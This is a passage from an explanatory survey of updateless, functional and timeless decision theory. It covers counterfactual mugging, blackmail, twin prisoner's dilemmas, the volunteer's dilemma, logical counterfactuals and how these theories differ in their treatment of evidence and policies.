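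A commenter replied that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin would cost you $100,000, and he targets everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he targets fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the blackmailer's reliability, but pointed out that the blackmailer can be reliable enough for FDT to recommend ruin over losing a dollar.

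Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, depends on a link between two people's decisions. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, so according to Schwarz FDT tells him to have them. Critics objected that the two choices were different because the father's existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe the choices were the same. Neither side can settle what FDT recommends without a precise account of how the two decisions are linked.

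Defenders of these theories often claim that agents who follow them end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. People disposed to refuse do better among everyone a blackmailer might consider, but among those he actually blackmails, the ones who pay do better. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, no matter how the problems came about, but concedes that he can't prove this test is the right one.

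He also suggests that a designer could get the benefits by changing what agents want instead of how they decide. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with her twin.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a disposition to pay Omega is useful, that it is rational to commit to paying in advance, and that it is rational to pay when asked even without a commitment. Causal decision theorists can accept that the disposition is useful, and that committing is rational if it comes early enough to influence the prediction. MacAskill proposes a "global" CDT, which evaluates characters and acts separately, each by its effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting may be the right act even if you should be the sort of person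 who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person you are. He and Schwarz deny only that making the sacrifice is rational when the time comes.

Several commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* thought the last step was trivial. One wrote that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays when asked had better pay when asked. Another objected that precommitting makes sense only while the result of the coin toss is unknown, and that the calculation changes afterward.

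In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett gives an example in which acting as if you had made the commitment you should have made would be a mistake. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. You get a $100 discount if you preregistered last year, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. But if you didn't preregister, joining loses you $50, so you should join only if you think it at least 50 percent likely that you did.

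The gym gives its discount to people who filled in a form, while Omega gives its $10,000 to anyone who would pay, with or without a prior commitment. Someone who pays spontaneously would have received the money on heads, but someone who needs a contract to bind her would not have received it without one. An updateless disposition is therefore valuable wherever there is no chance to commit. But concluding that paying is *rational* requires assuming that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy, which critics such as MacAskill reject.

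Barnett accepts that assumption but doesn't find the mugging itself a compelling argument for it, so she relies on Derek Parfit's case of a stranded traveller. The traveller is stuck in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver will rescue her if he believes that she will reward him once she is home. She cannot lie convincingly. If she is the type to update, she will see no reason to pay once she is safe, so the driver leaves her there. A traveller who chooses by policy gets home and pays. But she is paying for a rescue she received, while Omega's victim received nothing, so someone could consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

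A variant in the comments on Nesov's post does benefit the person who pays. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way. Someone who refuses because paying now can't affect what she would have done had the coin landed differently gets nothing. However, an agent who updates might also pay, if she takes her choice as evidence of what she would have done in the other case. The variant therefore supports treating one's decisions as linked more than it supports refusing to update.

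### Selfish values and the volunteer's dilemma

In UDT, the utility function applies to whole world histories. A history includes what happens to everyone but does not label any one person as "me". Usually a description such as a name and date of birth can identify the agent instead. This fails when the agent has exact copies, because they share the same program and memories and therefore the same utility function, so none of them can rank its own payoff above the others'.

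This matters in Bomb if the simulated person also sees a bomb and has the same kind of experiences as the real one, because neither can then tell which she is. A selfish person would reason that she should take Right, since Left will kill her if she is real and neither choice can hurt her if she is the simulation. UDT cannot express this preference for whichever one is "me". She would have to restate it as concern for everyone who fits her description, which is a different preference.

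Dai's later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now", among the problems that remained unsolved. According to the post, such values are not stable when an agent reflects on them, and UDT avoids the problem by assuming the agent has none, although humans seem to have them. For example, someone about to be copied would want either copy to give up $1 if that brought the other $10, but after the copying each copy would rather keep its dollar.

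*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) describes 1,000 agents who all run the same deterministic program and cannot communicate. Each can do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. If all the agents have the same observations, they all make the same choice, so either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets $0. Nobody volunteers, because getting $0 is better than losing $1.

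Now suppose each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer, according to loops. Agents that choose a whole policy before consulting their numbers, as in UDT1.1 or the policy version of FDT, can pick one such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, and the agents all pick the same one because they run the same program. The designated agent loses $1 and the other 999 gain $1 million each, so for an agent that doesn't yet know its number, the policy is worth 0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1, or just under $999,000. If the agents could instead randomize independently, they could expect at most about $992,000 each, by volunteering with a probability of about 0.7 percent.

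Number 1 is in the same position as someone who lost Omega's coin toss, since it pays for a policy that would have benefited it if it had drawn another number. If the policy maximizes the average payoff and utility equals dollars, number 1 would volunteer even at a much higher cost, as long as it was below $999 million. As loops points out, the theory does not depend on how fairly the policy treats each agent, and an agent who already knows it will lose the tie-break has no selfish reason to adopt the theory.

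The example also depends on how one describes the agents' selfishness. If each wants "my payoff" to be high, UDT needs a substitute for that goal, such as the average payoff of all 1,000 agents. If instead each agent's utility function refers to that agent by number, the agents no longer have the same program. Each then prefers a policy under which someone else volunteers, and they may not agree on one.

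### Which prior counts

The $4,950 figure in the mugging assumes that heads has a probability of 0.5. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, examines where that probability comes from. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you never held a belief about this coin. Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, in which case heads was never physically possible. The probability then reflects only what someone without your information would have thought. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that an agent need not pay if it was built for a world in which the coin lands tails and its prior contains no heads worlds.

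Another commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. If the prior probability of facing No-mega is p and that of playing Omega's game is 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent, so a UDT agent refuses if the two beings are equally likely. Seeing Omega doesn't change this, because UDT never discards the worlds in which No-mega was going to reward you for refusing. A UDT agent therefore needs a considered view of every being that might have rewarded or punished its policy, whereas a person who updates can forget about No-mega once Omega has appeared. Barnett makes a related point about a different game, in which a trickster keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and only then asks for money, so paying has no expected return.

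The hardest version replaces the coin with a fact of mathematics. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been even. Before calculating the digit, you would give each possibility a probability of one half. Afterwards you know that it is odd and could not have been otherwise. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so under a prior that obeys it, the winning case has probability 0 and you should refuse. If the prior instead represents what you believed before the calculation, you should pay.

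An agent that takes the second view has to decide how much of its mathematical knowledge to set aside. It can easily ignore one digit of pi, but if it ignored everything it had worked out, it could not work out which policy is best. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem logical updatelessness and list it among the major open questions in decision theory. Dai writes that it is unclear how to make even the most obvious approach work. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, but any real agent will sometimes think of possibilities that its prior left out.

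### Relatives in academic philosophy

Philosophers arrived at similar theories independently. In 2007 Kenny Easwaran described a proposal by Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, that you should plan all your future decisions to maximize your expected utility as of now, and stick to the plan. Von Korff had also come up with a version of counterfactual mugging.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory, from 2010, is closer to UDT. As Barnett explains it, the agent chooses a strategy π that assigns an act to every decision problem it could face, and ranks strategies by

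EU(π) = Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) U(o).

Each ICᵢ is a possible set of initial credences, the probabilities an agent should have before it has any evidence. Cr(ICᵢ) is the agent's confidence that ICᵢ is its own starting point, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. Meacham deliberately left the colon open to a causal or an evidential reading, so the theory rules out updating without specifying how decisions and outcomes are linked. Barnett complains that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should go back to its initial credences.

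Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps the causal link of CDT but has the agent evaluate policies:

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(policy = πₐ)) U(o).

Here πₐ is the policy of taking act a in the present problem, and "do" means that the agent considers the physical effects of having that policy, including its effects on anyone who predicts or simulates her. She ignores whatever she learned after her policy came into existence, but she can use what she knew before then. In Barnett's version of the mugging, with stakes of $5 and $1,000,000, paying is worth $499,997.50. If the coin had landed before her policy existed, the theory would let her use the result and refuse to pay, whereas a Meacham agent would go back to credences that gave heads a probability of one half.

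Because every link must be causal, Barnett has to say where a policy is physically located, and proposes that it is located in the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the board is a common cause of both agents' behaviour, so each can treat its policy as affecting the other, and they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write identical programs. Neither agent's policy causally influences the other's, so Barnett's theory treats the two cases differently. The agents cooperate in both cases under UDT, because their programs are the same.

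## How one agent's decision can depend on another's without contact

Suppose two copies of one deterministic program sit in separate rooms and play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each tries to maximize only its own payoff, both receive exactly the same input, and both know all this. Both copies will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2 each, and mutual defection, worth 1 each. If a copy can choose between those two outcomes, it should cooperate, but causal decision theorists deny that it can choose between them.

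CDT recommends defecting against a copy for the same reason as against a stranger. It treats the probability p that the other player cooperates as fixed, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1 (Soares and Fallenstein, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*).

### Lewis's case for defecting

David Lewis defended that choice in his 1979 paper, holding that a prisoner who defects on her replica is better off than she would have been if she had cooperated. *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates the view with two identical robots that are loyal to rival gangs, so neither wants to help the other. Both reason as Lewis did, and both defect. Either robot would reject the claim that the other would have cooperated if it had cooperated itself. It would answer that the other robot defected and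 would have done so regardless, so cooperating would only have meant a longer sentence.

Both sides agree that two robots that reason like Lewis will get 1 each, and that two that cooperate will get 2 each. The two sides disagree about what the other robot would have done if this one had acted differently. No experiment can settle that counterfactual, because this robot did not act differently.

A commenter on the post traced the dispute to two readings of the story. On one reading, an agent selects a policy, someone copies the agent, and both copies carry out the policy. On the other, the agent can still change its policy after the copying. Even then, if the copies are exact and deterministic, a copy gains no advantage by switching to defection, because the other copy switches too.

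Defenders of cooperation sometimes describe the link as a kind of control. Suppose the copies would win a fortune by raising different hands. They would fail every time, even if the rooms were light-years apart. In this sense, a copy that raises its left hand determines which hand the other copy raises, although no influence passes between them. The program and the input fixed both moves in advance. But if determinism leaves an agent free to choose its own move, it is hard to see why the agent should treat the other copy's identical move as beyond its choice.

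The values CDT assigns in this game also look odd. If a copy thinks the other has a 1 percent chance of cooperating, CDT values its cooperation at 0.02, even though the copy knows that it will receive 2 if it cooperates. Defenders of Lewis's view can answer that 0.02 measures the payoff its act would bring about with the other's move held fixed. But the copy knows that both will make the same move, so a comparison that relies on their moves differing seems a poor guide. The argument for cooperating is strongest here, but it applies only to exact copies with identical inputs, and people are never in that position.

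### From exact copies to similar reasoners

Two decisions are logically dependent if the same or related reasoning produces both, although neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a narrower term, subjunctive dependence, for systems that compute the same function, such as two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that subjunctive dependence may or may not involve causation. It does when one person does a sum and tells another the answer, but it need not when a predictor works through the same calculation as the person whose choice it predicts.

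The two programs do not need the same code. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm if the opponent's version were disguised or written in a foreign programming language. No method works in every case, because no program can decide whether any two given programs compute the same function. The two decisions can still be linked even if the agent cannot tell that they are. An unsure agent can assign a probability s to the other program's computing the same function, and assume that otherwise the two moves are unrelated. With the usual payoffs, cooperating gains 1 if the programs match and loses 1 if they don't, so the agent should cooperate if s is above one half.

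Different inputs can break the link between two agents' decisions, even if both agents run the same function. A function that returns "cooperate" for the input "you are player 1" could return "defect" for "you are player 2", so changing one answer need not change the other. In the volunteer's dilemma with serial numbers, loops thinks that a version of FDT that chooses single acts would treat the 1,000 agents as independent for this reason, and nobody would volunteer. UDT1.1 restores the link because agents with different inputs can still compute the same policy. This also works when the two players have different payoffs. Each can adopt the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate" before taking account of which player it is. But they must rank policies the same way, so agents with different priors or values may choose different policies.

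The link between two agents' decisions can be unreliable. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and that of defecting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent can draw this as a graph in which its own algorithm and a random variable jointly determine the opponent's move. Drawing the graph is easy only because the example specifies how the opponent works. Soares and Fallenstein don't know what the graph should look like if the opponent relies on an imperfect model of the agent, or if its algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

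The dependence is weakest when two agents merely reason along similar lines, as Hofstadter's superrational players are supposed to do. They may not compute any common function, but an agent that reaches a conclusion still has some reason to think that a similar reasoner has reached it too. Whether that evidence should affect its choice depends on how the agent evaluates acts it might not take.

### Supposing an output or conditioning on it

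UDT uses its mathematical intuition to estimate what would happen if the agent's computation gave a certain output. That "if" has two possible readings, which resemble the two that separate CDT from EDT but concern the output of a computation instead of a physical act.

The first reading uses a logical counterfactual. The agent supposes that its computation A returns a, works out what else would be different, and calculates

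EU(a) = Σₒ P(o if A were to return a) U(o),

where o ranges over the possible outcomes. The second uses logical conditional probability. The agent treats "A returns a" as a piece of information, updates its other beliefs on it, and calculates

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | A returns a) U(o).

With exact copies, both methods give 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Sylvester Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* calls the counterfactual version the standard formulation of UDT, but notes that Dai seems to have originally thought of the theory in conditional terms.

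Soares and Fallenstein describe how to make the counterfactual version precise with formal proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each action a, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that "if A returns a, the outcome is o". It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the game between copies, it starts with the payoff of 3 and finds no proof for either action, since neither copy can exploit the other. It then tries 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because the proof covers them wherever they occur.

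The difficulty is that in logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose someone uses the same proof search to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, when High would pay 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The axioms prove that the program never returns Medium, so they also prove that if it returned Medium, the payoff would be 3. If the search considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. An agent that runs the search on itself avoids this error. If the axioms proved that it would not take some action, they would also prove that this action led to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action or another that it had proved led to the best outcome. If it took the first, consistent axioms could not have proved that it wouldn't. If it took the other, no action would have been better. This guarantee does not extend to worlds with chance events, where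 no proof of a definite payoff exists. Running the search would also require the ability to tell which proofs exist, which no computer has.

Conditioning avoids impossible suppositions as long as the agent is unsure what it will do. But once the agent is certain that A will not return a, the conditional probability is undefined because its denominator is zero. Conditioning can also lead an agent to treat an outcome as an effect of its choice when both have a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If choosing to smoke is evidence of the condition, conditioning favors abstaining, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Kollin mentions Troll Bridge, a logical version of this problem in which most people think the counterfactual method gives the right answer, but is not sure what lesson to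 draw from it.

### Why near copies might defect

The choice of method matters more when the agents are only roughly alike. Real agents can't run ideal UDT, so they approximate it with samples and rules of thumb, and two agents will rarely do this in exactly the same way. Kollin treats the two approximations as separate computations that both derive from the ideal theory. In this model, each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation with some probability, and their errors are independent given that recommendation.

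An agent that uses logical counterfactuals considers what would happen if its own approximation of the ideal theory gave a different output. The other agent runs a different approximation, so the first agent treats the other's move as fixed and defects, as it would under CDT. An agent that instead conditions on its own output can still cooperate, because that output is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about the other agent's output.

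Suppose an agent initially thinks the ideal recommendation is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", and that each approximation matches it 90 percent of the time. The two moves agree if both approximations are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Cooperating is then worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. If each approximation matches the ideal only 80 percent of the time, the moves agree with a probability of 0.68. Cooperating is then worth 1.36 and defecting 1.64, so the agent defects. The break-even accuracy is about 85 percent.

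The link also disappears if the agent learns what the ideal theory recommends. The errors are independent by assumption, so an agent that already knows the recommendation learns nothing about the other's move from its own. Kollin therefore limits the claim to cases in which nothing screens off one output from the other. An agent that conditions may cooperate because it is uncertain, then lose that reason as its thinking improves. To keep that reason, it would have to be updateless about logic as well as observations, and how to do that is an open problem.

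Kollin considers whether the two agents might still happen to use the same approximation of UDT. By the calculation above, the counterfactual agent would need to think this more than 50 percent likely, and there are indefinitely many ways to approximate a theory. Kollin also considers whether there might be an obvious, standard approximation that both would choose. But the approximations would have to match exactly, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

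Another suggestion is that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin replies that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. That seems too strict, because it depends on treating an agent's answers to a whole class of problems as a single logical fact. If the relevant fact is only what UDT recommends in *this* game, two agents who work it out correctly share that fact, even if they differ elsewhere. It is harder to answer Kollin's further point that real situations are messy and agents will seldom follow the ideal theory exactly in any that matter.

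The agent could also act as if it were choosing the ideal theory's recommendation, which the other agent is trying to follow. Kollin doubts this is principled. If the agent's choice of its own output doesn't change the ideal recommendation, the agent is only pretending that it does and has no reason not to defect.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two developers might start their agents with slightly different simple principles, and the agents might then develop in different directions, leaving their decisions too weakly correlated to support cooperation. A crude agent might also fail to notice a correlation that exists. The argument weakens the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem less than the case for cooperation between similar strangers, because a predictor that models the agent's own approximation depends on that approximation. Supposing a different output therefore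 changes the prediction too.

### Do the necessary counterfactuals exist?

Kollin grants that it makes sense to suppose a different output. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never define this supposition, and doubts that anyone has a good model for it. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it and stop when they reach a contradiction, which is how they prove that there is no largest prime. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two implies that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

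Schwarz also points out that an agent supposing that FDT gives a different answer would have to remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Its degrees of belief would therefore break the laws of probability. The supposition is also about what FDT recommends everywhere and always, not about one event at one time. If FDT gave a different answer in one problem, its answers in others might change too, and an agent might then choose an act here because of its advantages in a different problem.

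Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2026), goes further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* and argues that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would solve their problem, but none of them can attach it. Taylor starts from a mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove what a computer program returns whenever it returns something. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program returns a different answer from the one it actually returns. The theory already proves the actual answer, so adding the supposition produces a contradiction unless some part of the theory is removed. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would violate by returning the wrong answer, and how this would affect other programs. They concede that such questions may have no meaning.

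The FDT paper assumes a graph that shows how changing one logical fact affects others. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to construct it and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares concede something similar in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and add that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. Taylor objects that Yudkowsky and Soares elsewhere describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and argues that the problem is not even well posed, so FDT cannot be adequately formalized. Taylor is criticizing FDT's formula for choosing single acts, not UDT or a theory that conditions on logical facts, but a version of UDT that relies on the same counterfactuals has the same problem.

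One reply is that people seem to reason well about some mathematical impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP. If it were true in a practical form, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That claim seems sensible even if someone proves that P = NP is false. This case is easier because we can imagine the consequences without deciding how the rest of mathematics would change. In the game between near copies, the agent needs to know how far the change spreads.

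Philosophers have logics for reasoning about impossible suppositions, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, examines what FDT needs from them. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* argues that such suppositions aren't that hard to model, and that the trouble is that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, a second calculator adding the same numbers would presumably show that sum too. It is less clear what a calculator would show if it were adding 6289 + 1048, or if it used a different method of addition.

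A parable called *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026) offers a different defence. A deterministic robot launches a pizza on a route that takes an hour, when a shorter one would have taken 15 minutes. In court, it argues that a perfect simulation of its station could never show it choosing the shorter route, so nobody can know how long that route would have taken. The judge accepts an ordinary trajectory simulation, which leaves the robot out and takes the launch velocity as an input. Deterministic agents can therefore plan with models that don't include themselves.

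A robot launching a pizza can leave its own program out of its model and treat the launch as a free input, because the trajectory depends only on the launch, not on why the robot chose it. A copy of the agent in another room is harder to model. If the agent leaves out only its own program, its model predicts one fixed move for the copy whatever the agent does, as causal decision theory requires. To make the copy's move vary with its own, the agent has to remove the copy's program too and use the same free input for both. The model doesn't determine whether the agent should do this for a program that is merely similar.

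The agent could instead suppose something possible. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't have it suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Taylor's earlier critique, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, considers a robot that discovers its source code, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that this code produces X. One of Taylor's alternatives is that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code. This handles exact copies well, because a copy made from the robot would have had the different code too. But if a stranger's program merely happens to match the robot's, it is unclear why the stranger's code would also have been different.

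Soares and Yudkowsky developed FDT at MIRI, a research institute. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives Soares's view of why an agent should consider options it won't take. A deterministic agent will take only one of its options, and the others are logically impossible, so it should try to ensure that the bad outcomes are among the impossible ones. This is a good reason to consider impossible options, but it doesn't give a method for working out what would follow from them.

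### Which function does a physical system compute?

MacAskill raised a separate objection in the essay that introduced Bomb. His example is a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it prints a minus sign where an ordinary one would not and omits it where an ordinary one would. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, but the same algorithm if it marks positive numbers there. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that no deeper fact settles whether they run the same algorithm. If he is right, FDT's recommendations could depend on how someone chooses to read the symbols.

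The objection is more pressing for brains than for computers, because a computer's designers specify what its outputs mean. Rescorla (2015) writes in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that a key task for those who believe the mind "computes" is to explain what that means. So a person who wants to know whether she and a stranger run the same decision algorithm lacks an agreed definition of what it means for a mind to run one, as well as evidence.

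*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replaces an abstract definition of sameness with a practical test of whether two algorithms are equivalent, and omits logical counterfactuals. This makes the theory easier to apply but excludes cases that the test does not cover.

MacAskill's example is also less damaging in a game than it first appears, because the payoffs determine which physical movements count as cooperating, whatever anyone calls them. Suppose the other player runs the agent's program but has its output wire reversed, so that it defects whenever the agent cooperates, and vice versa. Their moves are still perfectly correlated, and an agent that knows about the wire should defect, since it gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It needs to know how the two moves are correlated, but it doesn't need to know whether the algorithms are "really" the same. An agent that conditions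 can get this correlation directly from its beliefs about the physical moves, but an agent that uses logical counterfactuals still has to decide which computation to treat as different.

### Learning the link by predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that could learn such links. These agents form beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, whereas artificial agents usually model their environment as separate from themselves. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what another agent will do.

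Suppose one of these agents assigns a probability of 60 percent to universes in which the other player runs the same program, and 40 percent to universes in which the other tosses a fair coin. It hasn't decided what to do, and thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect in either kind of universe. If it cooperates, the other will cooperate with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, the other will defect with the same probability. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, the same as against the opponent that copies the agent 80 percent of the time. The calculation doesn't require a logical graph or a ruling on whether the programs are the same. As the agent observes more of the other's behaviour, the probabilities it assigns to the two kinds of universe change, and so does the strength of the link between the players' decisions.

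Meulemans and colleagues identify two ordinary sources of similarity between agents. Agents may have a common origin, such as AI systems built from the same base model or animals with the same genes, or they may independently find similar solutions to similar tasks. Their framework measures similarity by how much two agents' programs can be compressed together, so agents can be more or less similar.

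They also prove that some similarity is built into a prior that favours simple universes. Suppose describing an agent's program takes n bits. Describing two copies takes about n bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice, while two unrelated programs of that length take 2n. The prior halves a universe's weight for every extra bit, so it strongly favours the universe with copies. The actions of an agent with this prior are always some evidence about its environment, but the theorem guarantees only *some* evidence, which could be far too little to make cooperation worthwhile.

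In games with other agents, agents of this kind eventually reach, or come arbitrarily close to, what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. This result holds only if each agent initially considers the true universe possible. To guarantee this for agents that reason endlessly about one another, the paper relies on reflective oracles, idealized devices that no real computer can fully reproduce.

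The agents choose by conditioning, as under EDT, so they cooperate with exact copies they recognize as copies, but need not cooperate with anyone else. Their predictions about what actually happens become accurate, but an agent that always defects gets little evidence about how other agents behave when it cooperates. Two fairly similar agents could therefore keep defecting, each believing that the other would defect even if it cooperated, and never see evidence against that belief.

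## How timeless and functional decision theory differ from updateless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) share UDT's idea that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a computation wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky developed TDT at about the same time as Dai proposed UDT, and FDT followed in 2017. Exact copies cooperate under all three theories. The theories differ on what an agent should do with evidence it already has, whether it should choose an act or a policy, and how it should work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

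### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, contrasts Newcomb's problem with a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and fond of chewing gum, but the gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, abscesses kill 89 percent of those who chew gum and 99 percent of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Gum-chewers still die more often overall, because most of them have the gene. A CDT agent chews the gum and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while a simple EDT agent avoids the gum and takes one box.

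Many philosophers hold that Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem have the same structure. Yudkowsky replies that a CDT agent able to commit in advance would commit to taking one box, but would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum. The predictor's forecast therefore depends on her decision in a way that the gene does not.

Yudkowsky represents this dependence with causal graphs, whose arrows run from causes to effects. Under the standard rules for these graphs, if neither of two events influences the other and you know everything about their common causes, learning about one should tell you nothing new about the other. Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives an apparent exception. A factory builds two calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You have inspected every part of both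 machines but have not done the multiplication. When the one on Venus shows 56,088, you learn what the one on Mars will show. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both screens.

A TDT agent's graph contains a node of this kind for the output of its own decision computation. The agent chooses the action A with the highest value of

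Σₒ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and "□→" means "if it were the case that …, then …". To evaluate A, the agent cuts the node off from whatever would normally determine it, sets it to A, and recalculates everything downstream. This includes the agent's own act, the acts of its copies and the forecasts of anyone who predicts it.

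Cutting the node off from its causes prevents a mistake that Gary Drescher pointed out in the discussion. Suppose an agent's options include action 6, worth 6, and action 7, worth 7. While considering action 6, the agent might reason that it always picks the best action, so if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7. The cut stops the agent from drawing conclusions about its reasons from a choice it is only imagining.

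A TDT agent keeps everything it has observed, except that it recalculates anything that depends on its own computation. This matters in the case of the stranded traveller, usually called Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, the reward is $1,000, and being left behind would cost the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000. Followers of CDT or EDT would not pay once in town, so the driver almost always leaves them in the desert. A traveller who follows TDT reasons, once in town, that the driver would have left her in the desert if she were going to refuse, so she pays.

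In the counterfactual mugging, the agent learns that a coin landed tails, and nothing in her computation affected the toss. A TDT agent therefore holds "tails" fixed, concludes that paying can only lose her $100, and refuses. TDT differs most clearly from UDT in that a TDT agent can reconsider a fact only if it depended on her decision.

Timeless decision theory is less precise than its graphs suggest. Yudkowsky describes the core procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm because it needs extra steps. For predictors who sometimes err, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, with some probability of error, and admits that his reasoning for this is "somewhat ad-hoc".

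### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares express FDT in one equation, the fourth in their paper:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ 𝒜 of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities, for mathematical facts as well as physical ones |
| G | A graph of how changing one variable changes others, through causal or logical links |
| x | What the agent has observed |
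| a, 𝒜 | An action, and the set of available actions |
| V, E | The utility of the outcome, and the expected value |
| do(… = a) | Set this variable to a, recalculate whatever is downstream of it in G, and leave the rest alone |
| FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) | The variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of FDT, given P, G and x |
| argmax | Pick the action that gives the highest value |

The underlined expression on the right names the quantity on the left, so the definition refers to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless because the agent needs a variable that stands for its output but does not need to know the variable's value in advance. The logician Stephen Kleene showed how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

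In the same notation, a CDT agent maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). She sets her physical act instead of the output of her decision function, and conditions on what she has observed. In the FDT equation, x appears only as part of a variable's name. An FDT agent who sees y instead of x sets a different variable, the output of FDT on input y, and does not discard any possibilities. FDT's treatment of evidence is therefore closer to UDT's than to TDT's.

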